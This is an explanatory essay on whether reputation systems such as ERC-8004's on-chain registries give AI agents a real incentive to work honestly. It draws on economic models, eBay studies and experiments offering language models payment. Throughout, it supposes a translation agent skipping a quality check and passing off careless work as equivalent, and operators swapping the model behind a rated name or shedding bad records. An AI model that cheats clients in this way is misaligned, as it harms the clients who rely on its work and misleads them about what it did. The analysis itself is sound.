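# Reputation as an incentive for AI agents: does a stake in future standing change how they behave?

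## What reputation is meant to do for AI agents, and the argument in five premises

A reputation system for AI agents keeps a record of how each agent has performed and shows it to whoever may deal with that agent next. Customer ratings on online marketplaces are the familiar model. Systems for agents are newer, and people propose them for markets where software accepts paid work from strangers, often with no human watching the job.

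A small manufacturer in such a market might hire an AI agent to translate a forty-page safety manual into Polish for 60 dollars. The agent can check its translation against the original line by line, look up the technical terms and correct any errors, or it can hand in its first draft. The first draft takes less computing, looks much the same to a client who reads no Polish, and earns the same payment. The manufacturer does not know who runs the agent, and 60 dollars is too little to sue over. Reputation is supposed to give the agent a reason to check its work, because later clients will see how this job turned out.

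### What an agent consists of

A language-model agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools. Its main part is the model weights, billions of numbers fixed by training that the model uses to compute a continuation of a text. The system has four other parts. The prompt holds standing instructions ("translate into formal Polish, keep all units"). The memory keeps information between jobs, such as a glossary or notes on past clients. The tools might include a dictionary, a file converter, or a wallet that takes payment. The controlling code is an ordinary program that passes the job to the model, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and stops when the job is finished.

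The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and receives its earnings, and is usually not the company that trained the model. One set of weights can serve thousands of agents at once, each with its own prompt and operator, and the company that trained the model may never have heard of the translation network. An operator can also replace any part of the agent overnight, for instance by switching to a cheaper model, while the agent keeps its name and clients.

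So the second check on the safety manual could happen because the controlling code requires it on every job, because the prompt includes an instruction to do it, or because the model does it without being told. The reason will matter a good deal when we ask who or what a bad rating is supposed to influence.

### Reputation, standing and what there is to lose

Reputation is what others in a network believe or record about an agent's past conduct, for example 212 ratings with an average of 4.8 out of 5. Standing is the jobs, prices and access that reputation brings, and the same score can bring very different standing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of agents that can abandon a bad name, splits the record into a level F (how good the evaluations are) and a maturity M (how much evidence lies behind them). Both run from 0 to 1, and the volume of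 business v(F, M) rises with each. It is zero if either is zero, because neither a perfect score with no history nor a long history of bad work attracts anyone. A better score also increases business more when there is more evidence behind it.

The stake in standing is what an agent or its operator would lose if the standing fell. If a 4.8 rating brings the translation agent forty jobs a month, and a newcomer gets ten, the stake is the profit on thirty jobs a month for as long as it would take to rebuild that standing. A deposit, by contrast, is money that a party locks in advance and forfeits on misconduct. Blockchain developers call this "staking and slashing", so the two kinds of stake are easy to confuse. A rule can take a deposit immediately, whereas a stake in standing is lost only if future clients turn away.

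### Choosing better agents and making agents better

A record of past conduct can improve a market by helping participants choose whom to deal with or by penalising those who misbehave. The results may look the same to an outside observer.

Suppose a network has a hundred translation agents. Fifty are controlled by code that always runs a second check, and 2 in 100 of their translations contain a serious error. The other fifty never run the check, and 20 in 100 of their translations contain one. Nobody alters the agents, and ratings don't affect how they work. When clients choose at random, 11 translations in 100 contain a serious error. Once ratings show clients which agents are reliable, they send those agents nine jobs in ten. The rate falls to 3.8 in 100, a drop of almost two thirds, although no agent has changed how it works.

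That is a pure selection effect, since results improve because clients choose badly rated agents less often. An incentive effect occurs when an agent behaves better because its later treatment depends on how it behaves now. To find one in the translation network, an observer would have to compare how a single agent behaves on similar jobs with ratings on and off. There is an incentive effect if the agent checks its work more often when it will be rated, and does so because of the rating's consequences.

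Reputation can fail as a selection tool and as an incentive for different reasons. Selection relies on past behavior to predict future behavior, so it becomes less reliable when an operator swaps the model behind a well-rated name without disclosing it. An incentive works only while the agent still has future work to lose. On its last job before leaving the market, an agent that always checks its work will do so again, while an agent that checked only to protect its rating no longer has a reason to.

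### Who wants reputation for agents, and what for

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. They think the present course leads to an agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers to stop a crash from spreading to the human economy. They want guardrails in place beforehand, including infrastructure for establishing trust between agents, because people often cannot supervise these trades as they happen.

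The best-known concrete proposal, ERC-8004 (Ethereum Request for Comment 8004), also called "Trustless Agents", addresses a more specific worry about how a client can judge a stranger's agent. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and on which anyone may run small programs called contracts. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) starts from A2A, a protocol that lets agents describe their skills, exchange messages and hand over tasks. According to the proposal, A2A operates within organisations' boundaries and assumes that the two agents trust each other. It doesn't help a client judge an unfamiliar agent. A company that owned the whole translation market could solve that with its own database of ratings, but then everyone would have to trust the company, and the proposers want a record that no single party controls. They come from the Ethereum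 Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*.

The proposers mostly promise help with choosing agents. Their text covers discovering, selecting and interacting with agents, and it leaves deposits and penalties for validators to other protocols. Gatta and colleagues ask whether an agent treats its reputation as capital it could lose, and whether the prospect of losing it is enough to make the agent behave. A registry could be very good for choosing agents and still not make them behave.

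### What ERC-8004 records

The design has three registries, and each is a contract on the blockchain.

The Identity Registry issues every agent a numbered ERC-721 token, the type used for digital collectibles. The token links to a registration file that lists the agent's name, a description, the addresses where clients can reach it, and the kinds of trust evidence it supports. Each token also has an associated payout wallet.

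The Reputation Registry holds clients' feedback on agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first empirical study of the system in use, reports that each entry contains the agent's number, the client's address, a numerical value, and two free-form tags for what the value measures, such as uptime or success rate. The client can also link to a file with more detail, including the task and a proof of payment. A client can revoke an entry, which marks it as revoked but does not delete it, and anyone can attach a reply. The contract computes no official score, so whoever consults it must decide which clients and tags to average over.

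The Validation Registry is for independent checks. The agent's owner requests a check, and a validator returns a verdict. The verdict may be based on rerunning the job with a deposit at risk, a cryptographic proof, or tamper-resistant hardware. The design is meant to match the strength of the evidence to the value at risk, so client ratings would be enough for ordering a pizza, but a medical diagnosis would need stronger evidence.

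The rules on who may rate an agent under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* have loosened. In the August 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to leave feedback afterwards, and the rating stayed off the blockchain. A later revision kept the signed authorisation but put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found that the contracts now running let anyone rate an agent except its registered owner and the addresses the owner has authorised to manage it. Reviewers don't need to register, put down a deposit or have dealt with the agent before, and the rating can be almost any number.

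Some of this openness was deliberate. In the discussion thread on *ERC-8004*, a proposer explained that the group had considered requiring proof of payment with each rating but decided against it, partly because some services are free and some payments happen off the ledger. The proposer expected people to combine many ratings and weigh the reviewers, which is hard to do inside a contract. One commenter thought any single aggregate score would be dangerous because it would favour monopolies. Another objected that trust is always one party's trust in another for a particular kind of work, so a universal score would not measure anything specific.

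*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that most feedback comes from ordinary accounts and that agents seldom rate other agents. On BNB Smart Chain, another ledger that hosts the registries, Xiong and colleagues counted only 76 reviewers behind 29,444 entries. Proof of payment remains optional and rare. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payment controls for agent markets, cites Xiong and colleagues' finding that over 98% of entries on the three ledgers they examined include neither a payment nor a task.

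The record belongs to the token, not to the model or any particular person. The owner can transfer the token, and the history goes with it because the feedback refers to the token's number. The owner can also edit the registration file, and none of its required fields identifies the weights, the prompt or the code that does the work. A translation agent could therefore earn its 4.8 with one model and then take jobs with another. A participant in the proposal's thread asked whether there was any way to ensure consistent behavior from agents, and the registration file by itself offers none. In Gatta and colleagues' terms, the registry supplies a protocol identity, a persistent number on a ledger, but no economic identity, meaning a party who can be made to pay.

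ERC-8004 is in use but unfinished. Its identity and reputation contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. By 13 May, Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback entries on the three ledgers. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file naming at least one service. They found no Validation Registry running on any of the three, and Base's developer documentation, *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, lists only the identity and reputation contracts. In October 2026, *AgentValve* still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard.

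### The argument

Behind the hope that a record will make agents honest there is an argument, and it is easier to examine in pieces. Applied to any agent in any network with ratings, it runs:

1. The agent's standing is worth more than cheating would gain.
2. Others observe the agent's conduct and rate it correctly.
3. Nobody can shed a bad record or fake a good one cheaply.
4. The loss of standing falls on whatever chooses the agent's actions.
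5. Whatever chooses the actions gives weight to that loss.

Therefore whatever chooses the agent's actions has reason to choose honest and competent work.

For the translation agent, the first premise compares the few dollars of computing saved by skipping a check with the profit on thirty jobs a month. The agent would have more to gain by cheating if the client had also given it the password to a bank account. Economists have a formula for this comparison, which also accounts for how likely detection is and how much the future counts. The second premise requires that a bad translation lead to a bad rating, but the manufacturer, who reads no Polish, may give five stars for a clean layout and prompt delivery. The third rules out operators who escape bad ratings by starting again under a new name, and those who write their own glowing reviews.

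The fourth premise is that the loss falls on whatever made the choice. When clients turn away from the translation agent, the operator's income falls. But it was the model, running under a prompt and inside a loop of code, that let a doubtful term stand at line 340 of the manual, and it is not obvious that the model, or the running agent, has lost anything. The fifth premise is that the prospect of loss affects the choice. This is a separate premise because a chooser can bear a loss without being influenced by it. It may have no information about ratings, or it may have that information and give no weight to next month's jobs.

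Economic models tend to assume the last two premises without stating them. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the agent is a single forward-looking decision-maker who chooses the quality of the work, pays for it, collects the fees and bears the loss if its reputation is damaged. That is a fair simplification for a self-employed human translator. With a language-model agent, a model, a program and a firm may split the choosing, paying and collecting between them, so whether the simplification still holds has to be argued separately.

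If a premise fails, reputation is not what keeps the agent careful. The agent may still do careful work because its developer trained it to, or because the controlling code leaves it no alternative. The selection effect needs much less than the five premises, only ratings that track conduct and a name that stays with the system that earned them. In the earlier example, the fifty careful agents won extra jobs even though they had no interest in having them.

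### When the record cannot leave the network

A stronger version of the argument adds to the first premise that the agent's standing exists only inside the network. Suppose the translation agent, which gets forty jobs a month, considers moving to a rival network where an unknown agent gets ten. If the rival fully recognises the agent's old record, the agent loses no work by moving, and its operator has little reason to stay. If the rival ignores the record, the agent loses thirty jobs a month by leaving, which gives the operator a reason to keep it where it is.

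Ethereum advertised the reverse. Its announcement of 27 January 2026, reproduced in The Merkle's *Ethereum Signals ERC-8004 Mainnet Launch For AI Agents*, promised portable reputation and credibility that "travels everywhere". Any application can read the public registries, but each ledger has its own, and feedback stays on the ledger where clients left it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum proposal for joining the registries, describes its author's agent, which runs on three ledgers and has three token numbers and three separate scores. Nothing on any ledger proves that these belong to the same agent. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on more than one ledger and found no significant correlation.

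The stronger version of the argument tends to leave out that when a reputation is confined to one network, bad ratings stay behind along with good ones. An operator whose agent has ruined its name in one network enters the next with a blank record, no worse off than any other newcomer. If the full record followed the agent everywhere, honest operators could leave more easily, and every operator would stand to lose more by cheating. Confinement to a network also doesn't tie the record to its present owner, who can still transfer a token by itself even if clients on other ledgers ignore it.

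Tying the record to the network also gives an incentive only to operators who want to stay. If the operator of the translation agent plans to close the business at the end of the month, the thirty extra jobs are worth nothing to him after that, however firmly the record is tied to the network. The same is true of an operator who came for one large job, or one who has already decided to retire this agent and register another, because neither has any further use for the record they forfeit by leaving.

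## When a good record is worth more than cheating

The first premise is that an agent's standing is worth more than it would gain by cheating. Cheating brings in money today but loses money gradually over later jobs. To see which amount is larger for the translation agent, we need to know what a job costs and how many more jobs its operator expects.

### The no-cheating condition

Suppose the second check on the safety manual costs 10 dollars in computing. A careful translation then costs the operator 58 dollars and a careless one 48, and the client pays 60 for either. Skipping the check therefore gives the operator a one-time gain, G, of 10 dollars.

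If clients treat a disgraced agent like a newcomer, its jobs fall from forty a month to ten, so it loses three of every four jobs it would have had. Each careful job brings 2 dollars of profit, so the loss, L, averages 1.50 dollars for every later job the agent could have expected.

Those later jobs might never come, so let d be the chance that another job follows the present one. The next job comes with probability d, the one after it with probability d², and so on, which makes the expected loss L × (d + d² + d³ + …). If a bad record hurts the agent for only k jobs, the sum stops at d^k. Economists usually also discount later income because of the wait, and d can include that discount.

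Two further factors can shrink the loss. Clients may not notice the cheating, so p stands for the chance that they catch it. And whoever decides whether to run the check may care less about a dollar of future income than about a dollar saved today, or may not care at all. The weight w, between 0 and 1, allows for this. Honest work pays when

G ≤ w × p × L × (d + d² + … + d^k)

This is a simplified form of the standard no-cheating condition in economics. It covers a single act of cheating that clients discover either immediately or never.

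If d = 0.9 and the loss is certain, permanent and fully felt, the sum in brackets is 9, meaning the operator expects nine more jobs. The loss is then worth $13.50, which exceeds the $10 gained, so the check is worth running. Changing any one of these assumptions reverses the result.

| What changes | Expected loss (dollars) | What pays | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.50 | Checking | None |
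| Clients catch half of all cheating (p = 0.5) | 6.75 | Cheating | 2: others observe and rate correctly |
| The penalty lasts five jobs (k = 5) | about 5.50 | Cheating | 3: nobody sheds a bad record cheaply |
| The chooser counts half the loss (w = 0.5) | 6.75 | Cheating | 4 or 5: the loss falls on the chooser, who gives it weight |
| Everyone knows this is the last job (d = 0) | 0 | Cheating | 1: standing is worth more than cheating |

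A weight of one half can arise either because half the loss falls on somebody else or because the chooser bears all of it but counts only half. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, a critique of reputation systems for AI agents, call the property at issue "sanction sensitivity", meaning that a bad reputation must have consequences that change later conduct or restrict participation. They consider it the most important assumption behind such systems.

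Because the factors multiply, two mild weaknesses can do as much harm as one severe one. Suppose clients catch 80% of cheating and the chooser gives the loss 90% of its weight. Each shortfall looks small, but together they reduce the expected loss to 9.72 dollars, which makes skipping the check profitable.

The chance of detection can also be much lower than it first appears. The second check reduces serious errors from 20 in 100 translations to 2. Even if clients spotted every serious error, skipping the check would raise the chance of a bad rating by only 18 percentage points. With p at 0.18, the expected loss is 2.43 dollars, and the operator would need to expect about 37 more jobs, rather than nine, for checking to pay.

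A busy agent can easily meet that number, since thirty-seven jobs is about a month's work. An operator who expects to stay for a year, with 480 jobs to come, has 720 dollars at stake, so a 2% chance of detection would be enough. But if a bad record hurts for only five jobs, it can cost at most five times 1.50, or 7.50 dollars, no matter how many years the operator plans to stay.

### Why honest work has to earn more than it costs

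The operator in this example has future profit to lose only because a careful job earns 2 dollars. If competition pushed the price down to 58 dollars, the operator would lose nothing by losing future jobs, and L would be zero. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, built their theory of promises that no court enforces around this point. They assume a market that is very favorable to reputation. Buyers know who made each product and tell one another about bad quality at no cost, and by the next period all of them have stopped buying from a firm that cheated. The firm can't return to the industry under a new name.

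When the price just covers the cost of good quality, every firm in this market cheats because it has no future profits to protect. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they won't get, so firms end up selling only the minimum quality, which buyers can verify before they pay.

A price premium gives sellers a reason not to cheat. Buyers pay more than good work costs, and a seller who cheats loses that extra income on all later sales. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than other workers of equal ingenuity because customers trust them with precious metals.

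Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. Let c(q) be the cost of good work, c(q₀) the cost of the worst work that a seller can legally sell, and r the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. A seller who cheats earns the price minus c(q₀) once and then leaves the market. One who keeps working well earns the price minus c(q) now and on every later sale, a stream of income worth (1 + r)/r times the profit on one sale. Working well is the better choice when

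price ≥ c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

For the translation agent, the term in square brackets is the 10 dollars saved by skipping the check, and a d of 0.9 corresponds to an r of one ninth. The premium is then 1.11 dollars, so a client who pays less than 59.11 dollars should expect careless work. This assumes that an agent that cheats loses all its later business. If it would keep a quarter of its jobs after cheating, it needs a premium of about 1.48 dollars per job to make careful work worthwhile.

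Competition need not eliminate this profit, even though new agents cost little to launch. Shapiro argues that nobody trusts a newcomer, so it must sell its first careful job at the careless price, receiving 48 dollars for work that costs 58. The later premiums only pay back this 10-dollar investment. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the premium likewise deters sellers from cutting quality and compensates them for building a reputation. Klein and Leffler have sellers compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like a deposit that the seller loses if it cheats and customers leave, except that nobody else holds the money.

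Both answers work only if buyers understand that a price can be too low. A purchasing agent told to take the cheapest offer from any seller rated above 4.5 would push prices toward cost, which would remove the sellers' reason to deserve the rating.

The necessary premium is larger when clients learn about bad work late or miss some of it. If ten jobs pass before clients find out how well the agent did the first, a cheating agent can save 10 dollars on each, and by Shapiro's formula the premium rises from 1.11 to about 18.70 dollars a job. If clients learn promptly but overlook three quarters of bad work, the premium is 4.44 dollars. A minimum quality standard lowers the premium. Suppose the network's software rejected any translation that failed a basic automatic test, which raised the cost of the worst acceptable job to 54 dollars. Cheating would then save only 4 dollars, and a premium of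 44 cents would be enough.

A seller who has decided to cheat wants to sell as much as possible before word gets out. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a high enough premium can prevent this as long as the seller can't expand its output too far. With an interest rate of 5% per period, the increase has to stay below twenty times normal output. Klein and Leffler considered larger increases unrealistic because a factory's costs rise steeply as it expands. The condition is harder to meet with software. The operator of an AI agent can take on a thousand jobs at once, each at nearly the same cost, limited mainly by how many clients will hire the agent before the first bad ratings appear. Gatta and colleagues' model of AI agents includes a related pressure, because a better reputation also puts more of the clients' money within the agent's reach.

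### When everyone knows which job is the last

No premium is large enough to prevent cheating if both sides know when the business will end. Suppose the translation network will close after the agent's hundredth job. The operator skips the check on that job because there are no later jobs to lose, and the client expects this and pays only the careless price. The hundredth client will expect careless work whatever happens on job 99, so the operator has no reason to check that job either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

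Klein and Leffler describe this unravelling and point out that it depends on a known end date. If clients know that every firm closes eventually but can't say when, a premium may still keep quality up. Some clients will hire a seller on its last job and lose out, but hiring can still be worthwhile on average.

In 1982, two papers showed how good conduct could survive even when players know when their dealings will end. *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by Kreps and Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Milgrom and Roberts, dropped the assumption that everyone knows the other side's motives. In their models, a player's reputation is what others believe about its hidden type, or what kind of player it is.

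Their example is a chain store with branches in many towns, which faces a possible rival in each town in turn. In any one town, fighting a rival with low prices costs the chain more than it gains. If the number of towns is known, the unravelling argument applies, so the chain never fights and every rival enters. But if there is a small chance that the chain is a type that always fights, even an ordinary chain has a reason to fight early on, because giving way once would show that it is not that type and all the later rivals would enter.

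If a rival gains half a unit when the chain gives way and loses half a unit when the chain fights, the rival enters only when it thinks a fight is less likely than not. In Kreps and Wilson's solution with these payoffs, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is the fighting type keeps rivals out of the first 91 of 100 towns, and the bluff starts to fail only in the last nine.

A type that always does careful work can support quality in the same way. If clients think an agent's controlling code might run the second check on every job, an operator who is free to skip the check has reason to run it, since a careless job could show clients that the check is optional. Economists usually assume such types to make a proof work, but an operator can actually build an AI agent of this type by writing the check into its code. The operator can also delete the check overnight, so clients have less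 reason to think the agent is still the type it was last month.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, asked how much a patient seller facing a long stream of one-time customers can gain when those customers are unsure of its type. Suppose clients initially think there is one chance in a thousand that an agent always works carefully, and the agent does work carefully every time. Whenever a client considers careful work no more likely than not and then sees it, the estimated chance that the agent is always careful at least doubles. Nine doublings raise that chance from one in a thousand to above one half, after which clients expect careful work. At most nine clients can therefore distrust the agent, and the cost of convincing them is negligible to a patient operator. The argument requires those clients to see the work, so it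 doesn't help an agent that nobody hires.

It also becomes weaker when clients see conduct only through noisy ratings. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that under such conditions a seller can't keep up a false reputation forever. Once clients are confident in an agent, they put a single bad rating down to bad luck, so the operator can skip an occasional check with little harm to the agent's reputation. Suppose it skips one in four. Serious errors then appear in 6.5% of the agent's translations, against 2% for an agent that always checks. Over 40 jobs that is about three errors against one, which could easily be chance. Over 400 jobs it is 26 against 8, which is much less likely to be chance. Clients eventually learn that this agent is not the always-careful type, and from then on it will stay honest only if the plain no-cheating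 condition holds.

This doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine, because clients can learn so slowly that a patient seller collects most of the benefit before they find out. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a permanent reputation needs something that keeps renewing clients' uncertainty, such as ownership changes they can't observe.

### Favors between strangers

Agents may also do one another favors without payment. A translation agent might pass a corrected glossary to an agent it will never meet again. When third parties sustain such cooperation by helping those known to have helped others, biologists call it indirect reciprocity. Hu and colleagues cite the best-known condition for it, from Nowak and Sigmund, which is that cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing the other party's reputation (q) exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit (c/b).

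The threshold comes from comparing a helper with a freeloader in a population where everyone helps unless they know that the other party has refused to help. A helper gives up c on one occasion and receives b on another, for a net gain of b − c. A freeloader gives up nothing and receives b only from those who don't know its record, which comes to (1 − q) × b on average. Helping does better when b − c > (1 − q) × b, which simplifies to q > c/b. If the glossary costs 1 dollar to send and saves the other agent 5, potential helpers must know the record more than one time in five. If it saves only 1.25, they must know it more than four times in five.

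When a single future favor is at stake, an agent does better by not cheating if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the gain from cheating. Passing information along can raise the chance of being caught. In *Computational Models of Trust and Reputation*, Mui (2002) let simulated agents infer a stranger's reputation through indirect channels and found more cooperation than under existing schemes.

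In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, strategies that earn more leave more offspring, and helping spreads even though no player makes this calculation or has a motive to protect its name. Operators could make a network more cooperative in the same way by copying whichever agents earned the most. That would be closer to a selection effect than an incentive effect.

### What a record was worth on eBay

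Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured L in a real market in *The value of reputation on eBay*, using what they describe as the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay under a name with a net score above 2,000 and one negative rating. He made up 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. From each pair, he sold one randomly chosen lot under his established name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. Buyers got the same packing, shipping and correspondence under every name.

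In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of lots sold under the established name and 56% under the new ones. Buyers were willing to pay the established seller about 8.1% more, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Part of the difference may come from past customers rather than the public score. People who had rated the dealer before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established name and 11% of the bidding on the new ones.

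A second experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers to leave each of them one or two complaints. The dealer then sold 35 more matched pairs under new names with and without complaints. Lots sold 46% of the time without complaints and 40% with them, a difference that could be due to chance in so few sales, and sellers with clean records did not get higher prices. The researchers' best guess is that buyers looked only at the net score on the auction page and never clicked through to the complaints. L in the condition was therefore close to zero for a newcomer's first offence, and Resnick and colleagues remark that this should have let sellers cheat at a profit.

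The incentive to be honest looks stronger for an established seller. If a cheat were certain to be caught and lost only the 1.23-dollar premium on each future sale, the loss over about a dozen sales would outweigh the gain from taking 15 dollars and sending nothing. This dealer listed dozens of lots a week. But the experiment can't show that the premium kept anyone honest, because the same careful dealer sold under all the names.

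Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring conduct. In one by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, which Resnick and colleagues summarise, buyers chose whether to send money and sellers then chose whether to ship the goods. Sellers were more trustworthy when players could see each other's past play than when they couldn't, though less so than when the same two people traded repeatedly. A visible record therefore changed how human sellers acted as well as what buyers chose.

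Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*. When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales growth dropped from 5% to −8%. A 2006 draft reported a drop from 7% to −7%, so the direction is more certain than the exact size. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

A model in an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's paper would explain this. After the first bad rating, a seller has less reputation left to protect, so he makes less effort and collects more complaints. The no-cheating condition gives the same prediction when L falls. But the data would look similar if buyers were quicker to complain about a seller whom someone else had already criticised, or if the seller had taken on more orders than he could handle.

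Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than over their careers as a whole. This could be because sellers who have decided to quit stop making an effort, as the last-job argument predicts, or because a run of complaints drives them out.

### Who the sellers were

All these sellers were people, and the theory makes specific assumptions about their motives. Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that managers maximise wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake, which amounts to setting w at 1. This is easy to accept on eBay, where a small dealer who packs a parcel badly also reads the complaint and sells less the following week. The assumption may fit the operator of a translation agent just as well, but it may not fit the language model that does the translating.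 We need experiments to find out whether models act differently when they face a shorter future.

Assuming that sellers place no value on honesty may understate how honestly they behave. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that self-esteem or ethics might keep sellers honest even when the financial reward is too small. Buyers in their second experiment hardly reacted to the first complaints about a newcomer, yet sellers on eBay received negative ratings in only about 1% of transactions. That low rate may partly reflect buyers' reluctance to complain, and partly the honesty of sellers who would have sent the postcards anyway.

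## What ratings reward: honesty, effort, ability or the look of them

The second premise is that others observe an agent's conduct and rate it correctly. A postcard dealer's customers can do this fairly easily, because the card either arrives as described or it doesn't. It is harder for a translation agent's clients. A client who gives three stars may have caught the agent lying about a second check. The agent may also have skipped the check without claiming otherwise, or run it and still made mistakes because it is weak at technical Polish. The rating is the same in each case, but the threat of another one can correct only some of these faults.

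### Honesty, effort and ability

An agent is honest if it delivers what it agreed to and tells the client truthfully what it did. For a language-model agent, effort is the computing it does for the job, such as reasoning longer before answering, making a second pass over the text, or searching a terminology database. Ability is the quality the agent can reach with a given amount of effort, and it depends mainly on the agent's weights and tools.

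A human translator with poor ratings can study and improve, but a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed from one job to the next. Hu and colleagues argue that such a model can't learn through consequences. Notes in the agent's memory may help it avoid repeating a mistake, but they don't make the model itself more capable.

An agent's effort can vary from job to job, though often the agent doesn't control it. The operator decides how many passes the controlling code runs, how long the model may reason and which tools it may pay for. Within those limits, the model may still choose, for example, whether to look up a doubtful term.

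Ratings can therefore make a market more competent in two main ways. Clients can move their business to more capable agents, or an operator who is losing clients can buy access to a stronger model. The second is a real incentive effect, but it acts on the operator rather than on the model being replaced.

### Offering a model money

People who write prompts have long hoped that a model would try harder for a reward. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested tips of 1 to 1,000 dollars because of a social media post claiming that tips improve answers.

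Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Artificial Effort*, with 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from March 2026. Each model attempted eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. It did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised 50 cents per correct answer, 68.1% when it ruled out any payment and 68.5% when it was neutral. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either. Some p-values in the paper's tables exceed 1, which is impossible, so the plain averages are better evidence.

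In the same experiment, the best single models averaged 82.5% accuracy, while picking the best model for each task would have reached 93.1%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the picks rely on the same runs that measured accuracy. Even so, choosing models this way added about ten points, compared with half a point from promising money.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have no effort to adjust, since each query sets off a fixed computation whatever the prompt says about pay. Their experiment can't support so broad a claim because it left little room for extra effort to show. They set the models with adjustable reasoning to "high" and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and the models already scored 100% on addition.

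Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models can do better or worse work depending on the prompt. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, until the researchers could predict each model's choices with about 94% accuracy. They then gave the models writing tasks, including translation from Chinese, as a contest. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing the outcome attached to each.

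Entries written for a favored outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the prize made no detectable difference. Translations written for a favored outcome won 47.9%. But when Zhou and Ackerman added a passage urging the model to do its best, entries written with that passage won 76.8% of the comparisons, and translations won 61.8%. Attaching the contest to a harmful cause made the work worse. An operator who wants more careful work from these models would do better to ask for it than to offer them something they seem to like.

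Results for older models were similar. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, told five models, including GPT-4o, that completing a task would earn them 1,000 dollars. The models reported more motivation and picked that task over another more often, but rewards and threats had mixed effects on the quality of their work. Telling the models that a task was pointless reliably made their work worse. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some contrary evidence on threats, reporting strong associations between threats and changes in performance in three models, though its design can't establish that the threats caused the changes.

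A promise of 50 cents to a model with no wallet only weakly resembles a stake in future standing, because no later job depended on the answer and the model couldn't tell whether anyone would pay. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes incentives that a prompt only mentions from incentives built into the task's rewards. Its results suggest that lines such as "user satisfaction is your primary metric" have no effect unless the task's rewards reflect them. On that evidence, an operator shouldn't expect much from adding "your work will be rated" to a prompt. An agent whose ratings determine which jobs it gets is in a different situation, which these experiments didn't test.

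### Why a long record weakens the motive

Suppose for now that whoever controls the effort cares about the record. The effort needed for a good record then depends on how much clients still have to learn. The economist Bengt Holmström worked this out for managers in 1982, in what economists call the career-concerns model. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the published version without qualitatively changing the results.

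In the model nobody knows the manager's ability at the start, including the manager. What employers see is

result = ability + effort + luck

and they pay next year's salary according to the ability they infer. The manager works hard so that good results will pass for talent. Employers expect this and subtract the usual effort from what they see, so nobody is fooled. The manager still can't relax, because employers would take the weaker results as a sign of low ability.

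Suppose the translation agent's clients give their first guess about its ability as much weight as one job. After n jobs, their estimate is the average of that guess and the n results, so each job counts for 1/(n + 1). If the operator adds a dollar's worth of quality to the first job, the estimate rises by 50 cents for the second job, by 33 cents for the third, and so on. If the price follows the estimate and d is 0.9, as before, the extra later income is worth about $1.56. The same dollar of quality added to the hundredth job brings later income worth about 8 cents.

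The operator of a new agent would thus spend more than a dollar to add a dollar's worth of quality, while the operator of an established one would spend almost nothing. This is a problem for clients, who find a long record most reassuring. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found in the ERC-8004 registries had 1,552 entries averaging 99.9. One more ordinary rating would hardly move that average, whether the job was good or bad.

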